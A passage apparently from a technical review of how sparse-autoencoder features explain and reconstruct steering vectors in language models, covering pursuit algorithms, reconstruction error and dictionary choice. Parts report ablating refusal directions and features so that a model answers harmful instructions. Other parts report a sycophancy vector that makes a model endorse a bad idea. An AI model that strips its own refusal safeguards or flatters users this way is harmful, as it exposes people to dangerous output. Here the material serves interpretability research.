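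Subtracting the coefficients reduced the features that fire on most text, as intended. Some features active on more than half of all tokens had large values on each sentence, but the difference between those values was under 5. Most of the remaining features were easy to label and very low-level. Several responded to nearly the same word, and the largest responded to spaces.

Conmy and Nanda then built a vector from features whose labels made sense. They kept seven features from the positive sentence: three for weddings, two for "constantly" and two for text after "talking about". A reader of the table would probably have picked the same seven. The resulting vector was much worse than the original, even with the features at more than 30 times their normal strength.

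The hand-picked set left out the features without a sensible label and everything from the negative sentence. The negative sentence seems to have mattered a great deal, because steering improved drastically when Conmy and Nanda also subtracted three or five of its features. Those features responded to the word "constantly", which the vector subtracts from a space at the last position because of the padding. Someone choosing features related to weddings would have no reason to look there. Conmy and Nanda suspected that either these features affect the model unexpectedly or their two measures are flawed.

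As derived above, the full reconstruction differs from the original by exactly r, so r must account for both the reconstruction's weaker steering at medium strengths and its slight advantage at small and large ones. The test was hard for the method because random errors cannot average out with only one pair of sentences.

The feature list was more useful for deciding what to remove from the original vector. Projecting out two of the space features improved the steering and left the rest of the vector in place, including the part that the SAE can't express. Averaging over many pairs of prompts might have removed such features anyway. Conmy and Nanda called this a good hypothesis but hadn't tested it.

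### Searching the dictionary directly

In the same update from Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith studied what happens if one throws the encoder away. An SAE does two jobs: it learns a dictionary, and it picks coefficients for each input. Once the dictionary exists, any algorithm can do the picking. Smith calls this inference-time optimisation. For a steering vector, the task is to make

|v − Dc|²

as small as possible with at most k non-zero coefficients. No encoder takes part, so its bias can't affect the answer. The decoder's offset needs no attention either, since it has already cancelled out of a difference in means.

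An exact solution is infeasible because it would mean trying every combination of features, and a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 3 × 10¹⁵ combinations of four. The usual approximation is a greedy algorithm called matching pursuit. It picks the feature with the largest dot product with v, subtracts that multiple of the feature from v, and repeats on the remainder.

Features overlap, which makes the early coefficients wrong. Take the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the vector (1, 1). Matching pursuit picks (0.6, 0.8) with a coefficient of 1.4, then (1, 0) with 0.16, and is left with an error of (0, −0.12). Coefficients of 1.25 and 0.25 would have reproduced the vector exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds them by refitting all the chosen coefficients after every new pick. Exact refitting is slow on the chips that run language models, so Smith used an older approximation called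 gradient pursuit. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the remainder, r = v − Dc.
2. Take the dot product of every feature with r, and add the feature with the largest one to the chosen set.
3. Form a list g that holds these dot products for the chosen features and zero for all the others. This is the direction in which changing the coefficients reduces the error fastest.
4. Work out the best distance to move. Changing c by s·g changes the reconstruction by s·u, where u = Dg, so the new squared error is |r|² − 2s(u·r) + s²|u|². This is smallest at s = (u·r)/|u|².
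5. Replace c with c + s·g, and set any negative coefficient to zero.

After k steps, at most k features have non-zero coefficients. In the example above, the first two steps give the same 1.4 and 0.16 as matching pursuit, but further steps would move both coefficients towards the right values.

Step 5 clips negative coefficients because SAE coefficients are normally positive. For a steering vector, this brings back one of the encoder's faults. Consider again the vector (−1, 0), with feature 14004 at (1, 0) and feature 3517 at (−0.82, 0.57). If only positive coefficients are allowed, the search picks 3517 with a coefficient of 0.82 and can't improve on that, which is the same wrong answer the encoder gave. A search that picks the feature with the largest absolute dot product, and doesn't clip, finds −1 times 14004 in a single step.

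Allowing both signs still leaves a subtler problem. Mayne and colleagues point out that when two features are nearly opposite, more than one decomposition is possible. With the same two features, a signed search on (−0.9, 0.2) starts with "less of 14004", but on (−0.9, 0.3) it starts with "more of 3517", even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The search uses only the geometry, whereas encoding the examples first shows which of the two features fired.

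### Why the search and the encoder disagree about weak features

Smith compared the coefficients that gradient pursuit and the encoder gave to one interpretable feature. The coefficients agreed closely when the feature was strongly present but were barely correlated when it was weak. Gradient pursuit also tended to give a substantial coefficient to any feature it chose, while the encoder produced many tiny ones.

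Overlap between features accounts for at least some of this. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) writes out the dot product of feature i, which it calls φᵢ, with an activation built from several features of length 1:

φᵢ · a = zᵢ + Σ (φᵢ · φⱼ) zⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The sum is interference from other features. If feature j is present at strength 10 and has a cosine of 0.3 with feature i, then feature i gets a reading of 3 even when it is absent. The encoder takes all its readings at once, so it can remove the 3 only by raising a threshold or adjusting its weights, which also affects cases where feature i is present. A greedy search subtracts feature j before taking new readings, which removes the 3.

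One commenter suspected that the search's better reconstructions came mainly from uninterpretable adjustments at these low levels. Smith disagreed, because gradient pursuit still did better than two simpler methods, which were refitting the coefficients of the features the encoder chose and correcting the encoder's tendency to make every coefficient too small. The search therefore seems to choose better features, at least for reconstruction. Smith checked a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but didn't compare them systematically.

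### Whether the model uses what the search finds

A good approximation doesn't show that the model uses the chosen features. Smith explains that Anthropic's researchers had this worry when they decided to train dictionaries with SAEs instead of stronger methods. A language model has to read its activations in a few simple operations, so it can't plausibly run a long search to work out which features are present. A search might therefore find structure that the model can't use.

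Smith took the worry seriously but thought it much weaker for a dictionary that an SAE had already learned, since the search then chooses only among features that a simple encoder can detect. He had seen no evidence either way. Since then, some has appeared from dictionaries that researchers trained with an iterative method from the start:

- David Chanin, in *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, used matching pursuit as the encoder during training on Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* summarises the outcome: better reconstruction, but worse results than ordinary SAEs when a simple classifier had to detect concepts from a few features. Chanin advised against the method as a first choice for interpretability.
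- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces an iterative method of its own, BeFOND, and tests whether editing features can change one fact about an entity while leaving other facts alone. With 524,288 features on Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND scored 0.827, against 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE with the same training budget. A different iterative method scored only 0.685.

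The BeFOND result is more relevant to steering because its test edits the model. It suggests that iteration doesn't in itself lead to features that have no effect on the model. But both results concern new dictionaries, and Smith proposed searching an existing one.

A low error is also weak evidence for a long feature list, because adding features almost always lowers the error, whatever they mean. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given vector, so it would account for under 1% of the vector's squared length. Several hundred random directions would together account for far more. As a control on ordinary activations, Smith replaced the learned dictionary with a random one of the same size, and it performed very poorly. The same control would take little compute to run on a steering vector, and it matters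 most when the feature list is long.

### Refusal and sycophancy in Phi-3 Mini

The main test of gradient pursuit on steering vectors is in *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*. For the refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, the two features that matched or beat the original direction also performed nearly as well as a vector optimised directly for the behaviour. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same. One feature fires on text about refusing, and the other fires more on apologies.

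The researchers also tried other numbers of features. Three features matched the original direction most closely, but four gave the best overall behaviour. With 100 samples, the difference in behaviour could be due to chance.

Two other methods gave the same answer. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages put the same two features at the top. So did FISTA, an algorithm that minimises

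½|v − Dc|² + λ|c|₁

where |c|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and a larger λ leaves fewer of them non-zero. The researchers had to tune λ until exactly two features remained. FISTA's agreement with gradient pursuit is only moderately informative, since both were approximating the same vector with the same dictionary. The agreement with encode-then-subtract is better evidence, because that method started from activations, whereas the researchers had taken the refusal direction from a comparison of model weights.

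They acknowledged that the direction may not have been the best one to decompose, that most of the evaluation relied on a single safety classifier, and that performance fell with either more or fewer features. They had also trained eight sets of SAEs and reported the set and layer that seemed to reconstruct best. Having so many sets and layers to choose from makes a good result on one small test less surprising.

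The researchers derived the sycophancy vector from multiple-choice questions and applied it at layer 20. They asked the model whether everyone should eat candy for every meal. Without steering, it answered no. With the original vector at strength 100, it answered yes in increasingly garbled sentences, and at strength 120 the output became incoherent. They then reconstructed the vector from three features. At strength 100, this version made the model open with "Yes, I agree" and then, in most cases, explain why the idea was bad. The reconstructed vector therefore reproduced the agreeable opening much better than the changed opinion, but it produced no outright noise even at strength 150.

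The labels of the three features don't suggest sycophancy:

| Feature | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 15036 | answers, some of them wrong |
| 45142 | repeated phrases |
| 40352 | multiple-choice questions, just after the answer |

At least one of the three matches the format of the questions better than it matches the trait. The search may have failed, or it may have described the vector accurately, since a difference in means captures whatever separates the two sets of examples. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing which parts of the vector produce the steering effect.

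Feature 45142, labelled "repeated phrases", also shows how little we can learn from a feature's label. In a separate experiment, the researchers filled in each possible answer to MMLU questions and chose the one that activated this feature most. The chosen answer was right 56.1% of the time, not far below the model's own score of 68.8%. But three other features did equally well, and the sycophancy features did much worse on TruthfulQA, another question set, so feature 45142 probably isn't a general detector of truth.

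The results for sycophancy were even worse in Gemma and Gemma 2, where no sparse combination worked. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is a simple direction and sycophancy isn't, because the refusal test removed a direction from the model while the sycophancy test added one. Removing a direction only has to disrupt something the model uses, which may be easier than producing a new behaviour in readable sentences.

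The post also includes vectors found by an unsupervised search for edits that greatly change the model's later activations. One of these vectors made answers to an arithmetic question begin with an asterisk. Its reconstruction used two features. Steering with one did nothing interesting. When the researchers steered with the other and had the model write whole examples, the instructions in those examples were about arithmetic problems. Neither effect resembles the original vector's, and the researchers described these results as weak.

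### Comparisons of solvers since 2024

No one yet seems to have compared these solvers on steering vectors and measured the resulting steering. The closest work is *Line of Sight* (2025), which decomposes steering vectors in models that process both images and text. It uses ordinary gradient descent to maximise cosine similarity with the original vector while penalising the expected number of non-zero coefficients. It then uses the number of features needed to measure how well the dictionary contains the concept. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector found this way would need rescaling before anyone could compare its steering with the original's at the same strength.

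*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four ways of finding coefficients for ordinary activations, using fixed dictionaries of 4,096 features, and found that orthogonal matching pursuit was the most robust. The paper's explanation is that activations aren't exact sums of a few features, and that choosing one feature at a time handles this mismatch better than repeatedly revising the whole set. The result may well carry over to steering vectors, which are even less likely to be exact sums.

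A better solver may not help much. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known concepts so they could check whether a method recovered the right ones. They included combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. FISTA recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it was given the true dictionary. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did no better than the SAE's own encoder, even when it started from the encoder's output. Many of the learned features pointed in substantially wrong directions, which changing the coefficients cannot fix.

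Replacing the encoder may help more with steering vectors than it did in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, though the dictionary still limits the improvement. Their experiments varied which concepts occurred together, but every artificial input was still an ordinary sum of concepts. A steering vector is more unusual because it lacks the constant part of an activation, and the encoder can return almost the same list of features for it as for a vector of zeros.

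Results on editing are a little more encouraging. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* summarises experiments by Wenjie Sun, Di Wang and Lijie Hu, who replaced SAE encoders fully or partly with an iterative method. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, edits based on the resulting features generally scored higher. On Gemma, however, full replacement made one kind of SAE more likely to split a concept among several features. A solver that improves reconstruction error, labels or steering doesn't reliably improve the other two, so it still has to be tested on them.

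## What the reconstruction error does to the edit

Every way of finding coefficients leaves out part of the steering vector. When a researcher steers with the reconstruction Dc instead of the original vector v, omitting the missing part r can weaken the edit or change what it does. Increasing the steering strength fixes a weakened edit but not a changed one.

### Weaker or misdirected

Any reconstructed vector splits into a component along the original and a component at right angles to it:

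Dc = βv + w, where β = (v · Dc)/|v|² and v · w = 0

β measures the change of strength. If β is 0.6 and w is zero, steering with Dc at strength 10 is the same edit as steering with v at strength 6. The sideways component w is a push that the original edit never made. The error contains both changes, since r = (1 − β)v − w.

A reconstruction that only loses strength can look like a serious failure. Jalal-Kamali's vector raised the share of replies with clarifying questions from 40% to 60% at strength 6 and to 86% at strength 12. Suppose a reconstruction pointed in the same direction but was half as long. At strength 12 it would give 60%, a gain of 20 points instead of 46. Anyone comparing the two vectors only at that strength would conclude that the features had lost more than half of the behaviour, but at strength 24 the reconstruction would give 86%.

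Some solvers shorten the vector by design. A least-squares fit, such as orthogonal matching pursuit produces, leaves an error at right angles to Dc, because otherwise rescaling Dc would reduce the error further. It follows that Dc has length |v| times the cosine between the two vectors, and that β is the square of the cosine. (For a given set of features, the penalty in FISTA shortens the result even more.) The table gives the consequences, with lengths as fractions of |v|:

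| Cosine between v and Dc | β as fitted | β after rescaling Dc to the length of v | Length of w after rescaling until β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 3.87 |

If the fitted vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the original, it applies only a quarter of the original push. Scaling it to the original's length raises that to half. Scaling it up enough to restore the whole push also gives it a sideways component 1.73 times as long as the original vector, which could easily change other behaviours or make the text incoherent. Matching the lengths is therefore the minimum, and testing a range of strengths is better because it shows whether any strength recovers the behaviour with acceptable side effects.

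A steering vector's length needs controlling even when no one is comparing a reconstruction with its original. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) builds steering vectors for robot-control models from SAE features that differ between two classes of example. The number of features that survive its filters varies by task, and the vector's length varies with it, so the method rescales every vector to length 1. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead matches edits by how far they shift the model's output distribution, a sensible alternative because two edits of equal length can affect a model by very different amounts.

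### Estimating the lost effect

For a small push, the lost effect is roughly α(g · r), as in the first section, where g is the gradient of the behaviour measure. Substituting the split gives

lost effect ≈ α(1 − β)(g · v) − α(g · w)

and dividing the reconstruction's effect by the original's gives

E(Dc)/E(v) ≈ β + (g · w)/(g · v)

When β = 0.6 and the behaviour doesn't respond to w, the ratio is 0.6, and a higher strength makes up the difference. If w pushes against the behaviour by 0.6 times the original's effect, the ratio is zero at every strength under this approximation. If w pushes towards the behaviour by 0.4 times the original's effect, the ratio is 1, and the reconstruction passes the test partly by doing something that v didn't do.

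The estimate takes little compute because one backward pass through the model gives g. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, checked an estimate of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, using a task where the model chooses the right verb form after prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers replaced the SAE's error at one layer with the error from a matching prompt that had a different subject, then measured the change in the model's preference between the two verb forms. The gradient times the difference between the errors correlated almost perfectly with the measured change, although the estimate was flat over some ranges where the true effect varied. Averaging the gradient at several points between the original and replacement values takes more compute but helps when the model's response is nonlinear.

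These were errors on activations, swapped one layer at a time. Strong steering moves an activation much further, so the estimate may be less accurate there. It's still useful for identifying which behaviours an error could disrupt before a full sweep.

The same project had a problem with ratios. The researchers scored a circuit, meaning a selected set of features and errors, by the share of the model's performance that it kept. On prompts where the model barely preferred the right verb, the denominator was close to zero and the scores became very large. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, one circuit's average score fell from 0.833 to 0.526. That circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. E(Dc)/E(v) has the same weakness when computed for each prompt separately. Dividing one average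 effect by the other mostly avoids the problem, but it also hides this kind of difference between prompts.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors damage a model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size. His post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on two million tokens of text. He compared the effect of replacing each activation x with its reconstruction to the effect of replacing it with a randomly chosen point at the same distance from x. His main measure was the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and its new ones, which is zero if they are identical.

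The reconstructions raised the divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The increase in prediction loss showed a similar gap. The whole distribution shifted, so the averages weren't driven by a few extreme cases. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the divergence at that token was still more than twice as high with the reconstruction, so the gap wasn't a matter of errors building up over many tokens. In SAEs for attention outputs, which carry one layer's contribution rather than the whole accumulated stream, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

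Older SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are too short, a fault called shrinkage, so Gurnee also tried keeping the activation's original direction and changing only its length to match the reconstruction's. This hardly changed the predictions, so the damage came from the change in direction, not length. Benjamin Wright pointed out that this correction was similar but not identical to a fine-tuning method he had proposed for fixing shrinkage. Gurnee replied that an SAE might shrink some features more than others, which would also change the direction. No single rescaling can undo that, so his test rules out only uniform shrinkage as the cause.

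Other commenters questioned the comparison with random directions. A random direction is a weak baseline because most directions have little effect on a model's output. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any particular direction that the later layers use. One commenter argued that a *good* SAE should fail this test. If its features are the directions that the model uses, then slightly wrong coefficients put the whole error into directions that matter. Gurnee thought the argument had some merit but pointed out that it predicts consistently bad reconstructions. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many were about as harmful as a typical random point and others were far worse.

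A partial replication by another commenter had mixed results. The commenter tested early attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching cosine instead of distance. In GPT-2's first attention layer, the result was reversed, and the random change was much more damaging. The cosine in that test was low, and the commenter suggested that SAEs might do less damage than random changes when the error is large and more when it is small.

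The objection about random directions has held up best. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarises two follow-ups, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim. Both found that the gap disappears when SAE errors are compared with the direction from one random activation to another instead of with a random direction. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes that resemble real differences between texts. This is still a concern for steering, because a difference in means is itself made of such differences, and an error in a realistic direction can have a much larger effect than its length suggests.

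### Dark matter

Interpretability researchers call what an SAE fails to reproduce its "dark matter". Engels and colleagues asked how much of it follows from the activation by a simple rule. They ran SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On 150,000 of these they fitted a linear map from each activation to its error, and they tested the map on the rest:

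e(x) = Bx + b + n(x)

Here e is the error, B is a matrix, b is a constant, and n is whatever the linear map can't predict. They summarise the outcome as about half of the error vector being linearly predictable. The exact figure, an R² averaged over the vector's entries, ran from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit predicted the squared length of the error much better, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. (The abstract gives over 90%.)

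Shi and colleagues caution against reading "about half" as half of the error's variance, because averaging R² over entries gives a nearly constant entry as much weight as a highly variable one. If an error had two entries with variances of 99 and 1, a map that predicted the second perfectly and the first not at all would have an average R² of 0.5 but account for only 1% of the variance.

If a fixed matrix can predict part of the error, Bx, there are regions of activation space that the SAE mostly fails to reproduce, probably because it hasn't learned the features that lie there. Shrinkage would also produce a predictable error, but Bx would then point along x, with a cosine near 1, and the measured cosine was about 0.5. The linear part also shrank as dictionaries grew wider with about the same number of active features, as expected if the wider dictionaries were learning missing features.

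The remainder n, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, by contrast stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left more variance unexplained (0.59 against 0.54), and its features scored about five percentage points lower on automated labelling. These differences are modest, but both suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE itself. Gradient pursuit, the search from the previous section, cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

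The nonlinear part of the error, which larger dictionaries don't seem to remove, also harms the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues put SAE reconstructions into Gemma 2 9B and added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part repaired the prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

Published figures for dark matter need care, because they count different things. Shi and colleagues collect several of them:

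| Model | What the figure counts | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | variance of middle-layer activations | at most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | variance of activations, fitted for a dictionary of n features | 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317) |
| An 18-layer model | influence from input to output, weighted by strength, that passes through error terms | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | prompts whose feature graph didn't give its authors a satisfying insight | about three quarters |

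The formula for Gemma gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. Its constant, 0.186, is what would remain with an infinitely large dictionary if the trend continued, but nobody has shown that it does. These numbers can't be converted into one another, and none of them is the share of a steering vector's effect that a reconstruction loses.

### From activations to steering vectors

Gurnee studied errors on ordinary activations, as did Engels and colleagues. How much their experiments imply about r depends on how a researcher found the coefficients.

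If the researcher encoded the examples first and subtracted afterwards, r is the difference between the average errors on the two sets. Putting the linear fit into that difference gives

r = Bv + (n̄⁺ − n̄⁻)

The constant b cancels, and the linear part becomes Bv, the same matrix B applied to the steering vector v. Averaging over more examples does not reduce Bv, so the loss would be systematic. B could be known before the vector is made.

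How much of a steering vector v is lost depends on its direction. If the SAE reproduces one direction perfectly but loses 90% of another, a steering vector along the first is preserved, while one along the second is mostly lost. B is the same in both cases, and so is the R² of the fit on ordinary text, so R² doesn't measure how much a particular vector loses. The average of n might also differ between the two sets of examples, especially when the prompts look nothing like the text used for the fit. Computing Bv takes one matrix multiplication, so it would be an easy check to add to a decomposition.

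Even this link disappears if the researcher fed v to the encoder or searched the dictionary for it directly. The encoder's error on a short difference vector comes mostly from the bias, and a search introduces other errors. In either case, activation results show only that the dictionary has gaps.

Good reconstruction of activations doesn't predict good steering either. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer and found that neither unexplained variance nor the number of active features had a consistent relationship with the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The researchers still expect a very poor SAE to do badly. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) also found, outside language, that reconstruction quality didn't identify the better dictionaries. The researchers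 displaced a detection mask in the model's input, then used steering to try to repair the output. One SAE left only 3.2% of the variance unexplained. But with all edits at equal length, vectors built from the features of 15 dictionaries did worse on average than a plain difference in means, and even the best did worse than principal component analysis, which takes much less compute.

In both studies the researchers built new vectors from selected features instead of reconstructing a given vector, so the results are only indirect evidence about r. But they cast doubt on using reconstruction quality as a filter, as *COAST* does when it drops any task on which the SAE explains less than 80% of the variance. The most direct evidence on a vector's own remainder is still the swapping experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where about 93% of a concept vector's variance had very little effect on the named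 answer.

### Leaving the error in place

The simplest remedy for an error is not to throw it away. If an activation is h = Df + b_dec + e, where e is the SAE's error, a researcher can change the coefficients from f to f′ without losing e by adding only the difference between them:

h ← h + D(f′ − f)

If f′ = f, the edit changes nothing, but this isn't true of some steering methods. *SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, describes the common practice of adding a scaled feature to the SAE's *output* and passing the result back to the model. This replaces h with h − e + αd, where d is the feature's direction. The edit changes the model even at α = 0 because it deletes the error e, and in a comparison with the unedited model, the resulting damage will look like an effect of the feature. A fair baseline would be the model running on unedited reconstructions.

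Steering with a reconstructed vector, h + αDc, keeps the activation's error e. What it drops is r, the error of the steering vector. Keeping that as well gives

h + α(Dc + r) = h + αv

which is the original edit. Behavioural fidelity is now perfect, whatever the features are. It would be perfect if every coefficient were zero, or if someone had picked the features by lot. The match is therefore no evidence for the labels. If the first-order estimate attributes 70% of the effect to Dc and 30% to r, the labels address the 70% at most, and steering with r alone is a way to test the other 30%.

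Keeping the reconstruction error r is more useful when the aim is to *change* the vector, as when Conmy and Nanda removed space features from their wedding vector. Replacing c with c′ then gives v + D(c′ − c), so any change in behaviour comes from the features the researcher edited.

The verb experiment in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* shows how much a circuit can depend on information hidden in the error terms. Replacing the errors at the last token with their averages, at every layer except the final two, reduced the circuit's score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 labelled features in the layers around 18 and 19 to their normal values, with the errors still averaged, raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the averaging method.

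The errors at earlier layers apparently helped the model compute well-labeled features at later layers. Decomposing the activation at an early layer would have left this information entirely in the error. The researchers suspected that the errors hold intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, though the errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs had missed. One commenter proposed that the error only keeps the activation similar to what later layers normally receive. That explanation fits less well with another result. Giving the model the error from a prompt with a different subject pushed it towards the other verb form, so the error seems to carry information about the prompt.

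Shi and colleagues make the same point about larger feature graphs, where researchers add error terms so that the graph's output matches the model's exactly. The error terms guarantee this match by including the computation that the features don't explain.

### Training for smaller or less harmful errors

Another approach is to change what the SAE learns. An ordinary SAE minimises squared error, which treats all directions alike. An end-to-end SAE, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on the model's output instead. Training puts the reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and penalises both the divergence between the new predictions and the original ones and the number or size of active features. Reconstruction errors that don't affect the output are therefore not penalised, which is how such an SAE could use two features for a direction that took an ordinary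 SAE 593.

In terms of the first-order estimate, this training is designed to reduce g · e rather than |e|. That is closer to what steering needs, but the guarantee covers only unsteered activations on ordinary text. A direction that has no effect there may still matter when a steering vector pushes activations far along it. End-to-end training also made the explanation less stable, and labels that change with the random seed explain a vector poorly even if the reconstruction steers well. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs trained only on the output learned different features from different random starts, while ordinary SAEs and a variant that also had to match the activations of later layers were stable.

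*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* trains features at one layer to predict the features active at the next. It reports steering and reconstruction quality separately because features trained for reconstruction aren't necessarily useful for steering.

Researchers can also keep the usual objective and train SAEs on a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. In tests on activations, these SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, harmed the model's performance less when inserted into it, and left error that linear maps predicted less well. This last result fits the idea that the medical SAEs had learned many of the missing features and left a smaller, more nonlinear remainder.

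*Domain specific SAEs* describes three ways of adapting to a narrow dataset: fine-tune a general SAE, train a small one from scratch, or train a second SAE on the errors of the first. The last fits steering vectors neatly, because it turns part of the remainder into labelled features:

v = Dc + D₂c₂ + r₂

where D₂ is the second dictionary and r₂ is what both leave out. Whether r₂ has less effect on the behaviour than r did is again something to measure. Hiramatsu and colleagues take specialisation furthest by training on difference vectors directly, without first centring them on their average. Their SAE's training error is then an error on steering vectors, so the gap between the two kinds of error never opens.

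*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* provides the best evidence that training an SAE on specialised data helps it reconstruct an existing steering vector. SAEs trained on web text for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, couldn't reconstruct its refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and the feature most related to refusal steered worse than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat conversations gave a sparser, more faithful and more interpretable reconstruction.

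## How feature splitting and the choice of dictionary change the explanation

The explanation of a steering vector depends heavily on the dictionary. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs with the same settings but different datasets. Both used activations from layer 13 of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, which has 24 layers. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

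The two SAEs are fairly similar by the usual measures, but their explanations of the model's refusal vector have much less in common. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in activations with an average of 57 active features, and the web-text SAE explained 75% with an average of 75.

### Two explanations of one refusal vector

The vector comes from the last token of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and its coefficients come from encoding first and subtracting afterwards. These are the three largest coefficients from each SAE, with the researchers' readings of the features:

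| SAE | Feature | Coefficient | When the feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | control tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | the same, often when the request is sexual |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 9542 | 1.18 | control tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
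| Web text | 26531 | 0.99 | line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | 12276 | −0.84 | control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

Control tokens are the markers that a chat format puts around each message. The chat SAE's list makes sense as an account of refusal. The web-text SAE has a similar feature for harmless instructions, but its top two labels have no apparent connection to refusal.

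The list of features from the web-text SAE also has to be much longer. Even with refitted coefficients, it took more than 32 of them to reconstruct the vector better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

Ranking by coefficient also left the web-text SAE's most relevant feature, 25271, out of the top three, even though it aligns with the refusal vector better than any other feature in that dictionary. It probably ranks low because it often fires on or near harmful words such as "bomb", whereas the vector comes from the end of the prompt. Kissane and colleagues interpret it as a coarse feature for mentions of harm.

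They then tested the best-aligned feature from each SAE by removing its direction at every layer and position while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature bypassed more refusals than removing the web-text feature, and slightly more than removing the original vector. They read some of the replies to check that the model still worked, but didn't measure its general ability or score how harmful the replies were.

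The experiment is limited because it used one small model, one SAE design and one SAE per dataset, and its labels came from a quick look at the top examples. A few side results make a fluke less likely. An SAE trained on instructions alone, with only 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the vector better than the web-text SAE. So did an SAE trained on chats with activations from the base model, which has had no chat training, even though the vector came from the chat model. The choice of text therefore seems to matter more than the choice of model. Krzyzanowski had earlier found that a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B was spread over many features of a Gemma Scope SAE trained on ordinary pre-training text.

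Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE to dedicate one of its 32,768 features to them. They also mention that the dictionary may instead contain the concept split across many features.

### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when an SAE divides one concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with spelling, which is convenient because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activation on the word itself. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, directly on the activations, then looked for SAE features that detected the same letter.

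One Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features had two features for the letter L. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and feature 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". The researchers searched for such splits automatically by training a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

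A two-way split does little harm, since both labels are correct and anyone can put the halves back together. But suppose that a small dictionary has one feature for refusing, and a larger one has fifty, each for refusing a different kind of request. If the fifty kinds are equally common among the examples, encoding first and subtracting turns one coefficient of 1 into fifty coefficients of 0.02. A top-ten list would then keep at most a fifth of the concept. It might keep none of it, because ten minor differences in punctuation with coefficients of 0.05 would outrank all fifty refusal features. (The wedding vector's several features for nearly the same word were a mild case.)

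Searching the dictionary directly gives larger coefficients but doesn't necessarily shorten the list. Let the steering vector be the direction that the fifty features share, let each feature have a cosine of 0.3 with it, and let their unshared parts be at right angles to one another. The best fit with k of the features covers this share of the vector's squared length:

0.09k / (0.09k + 0.91)

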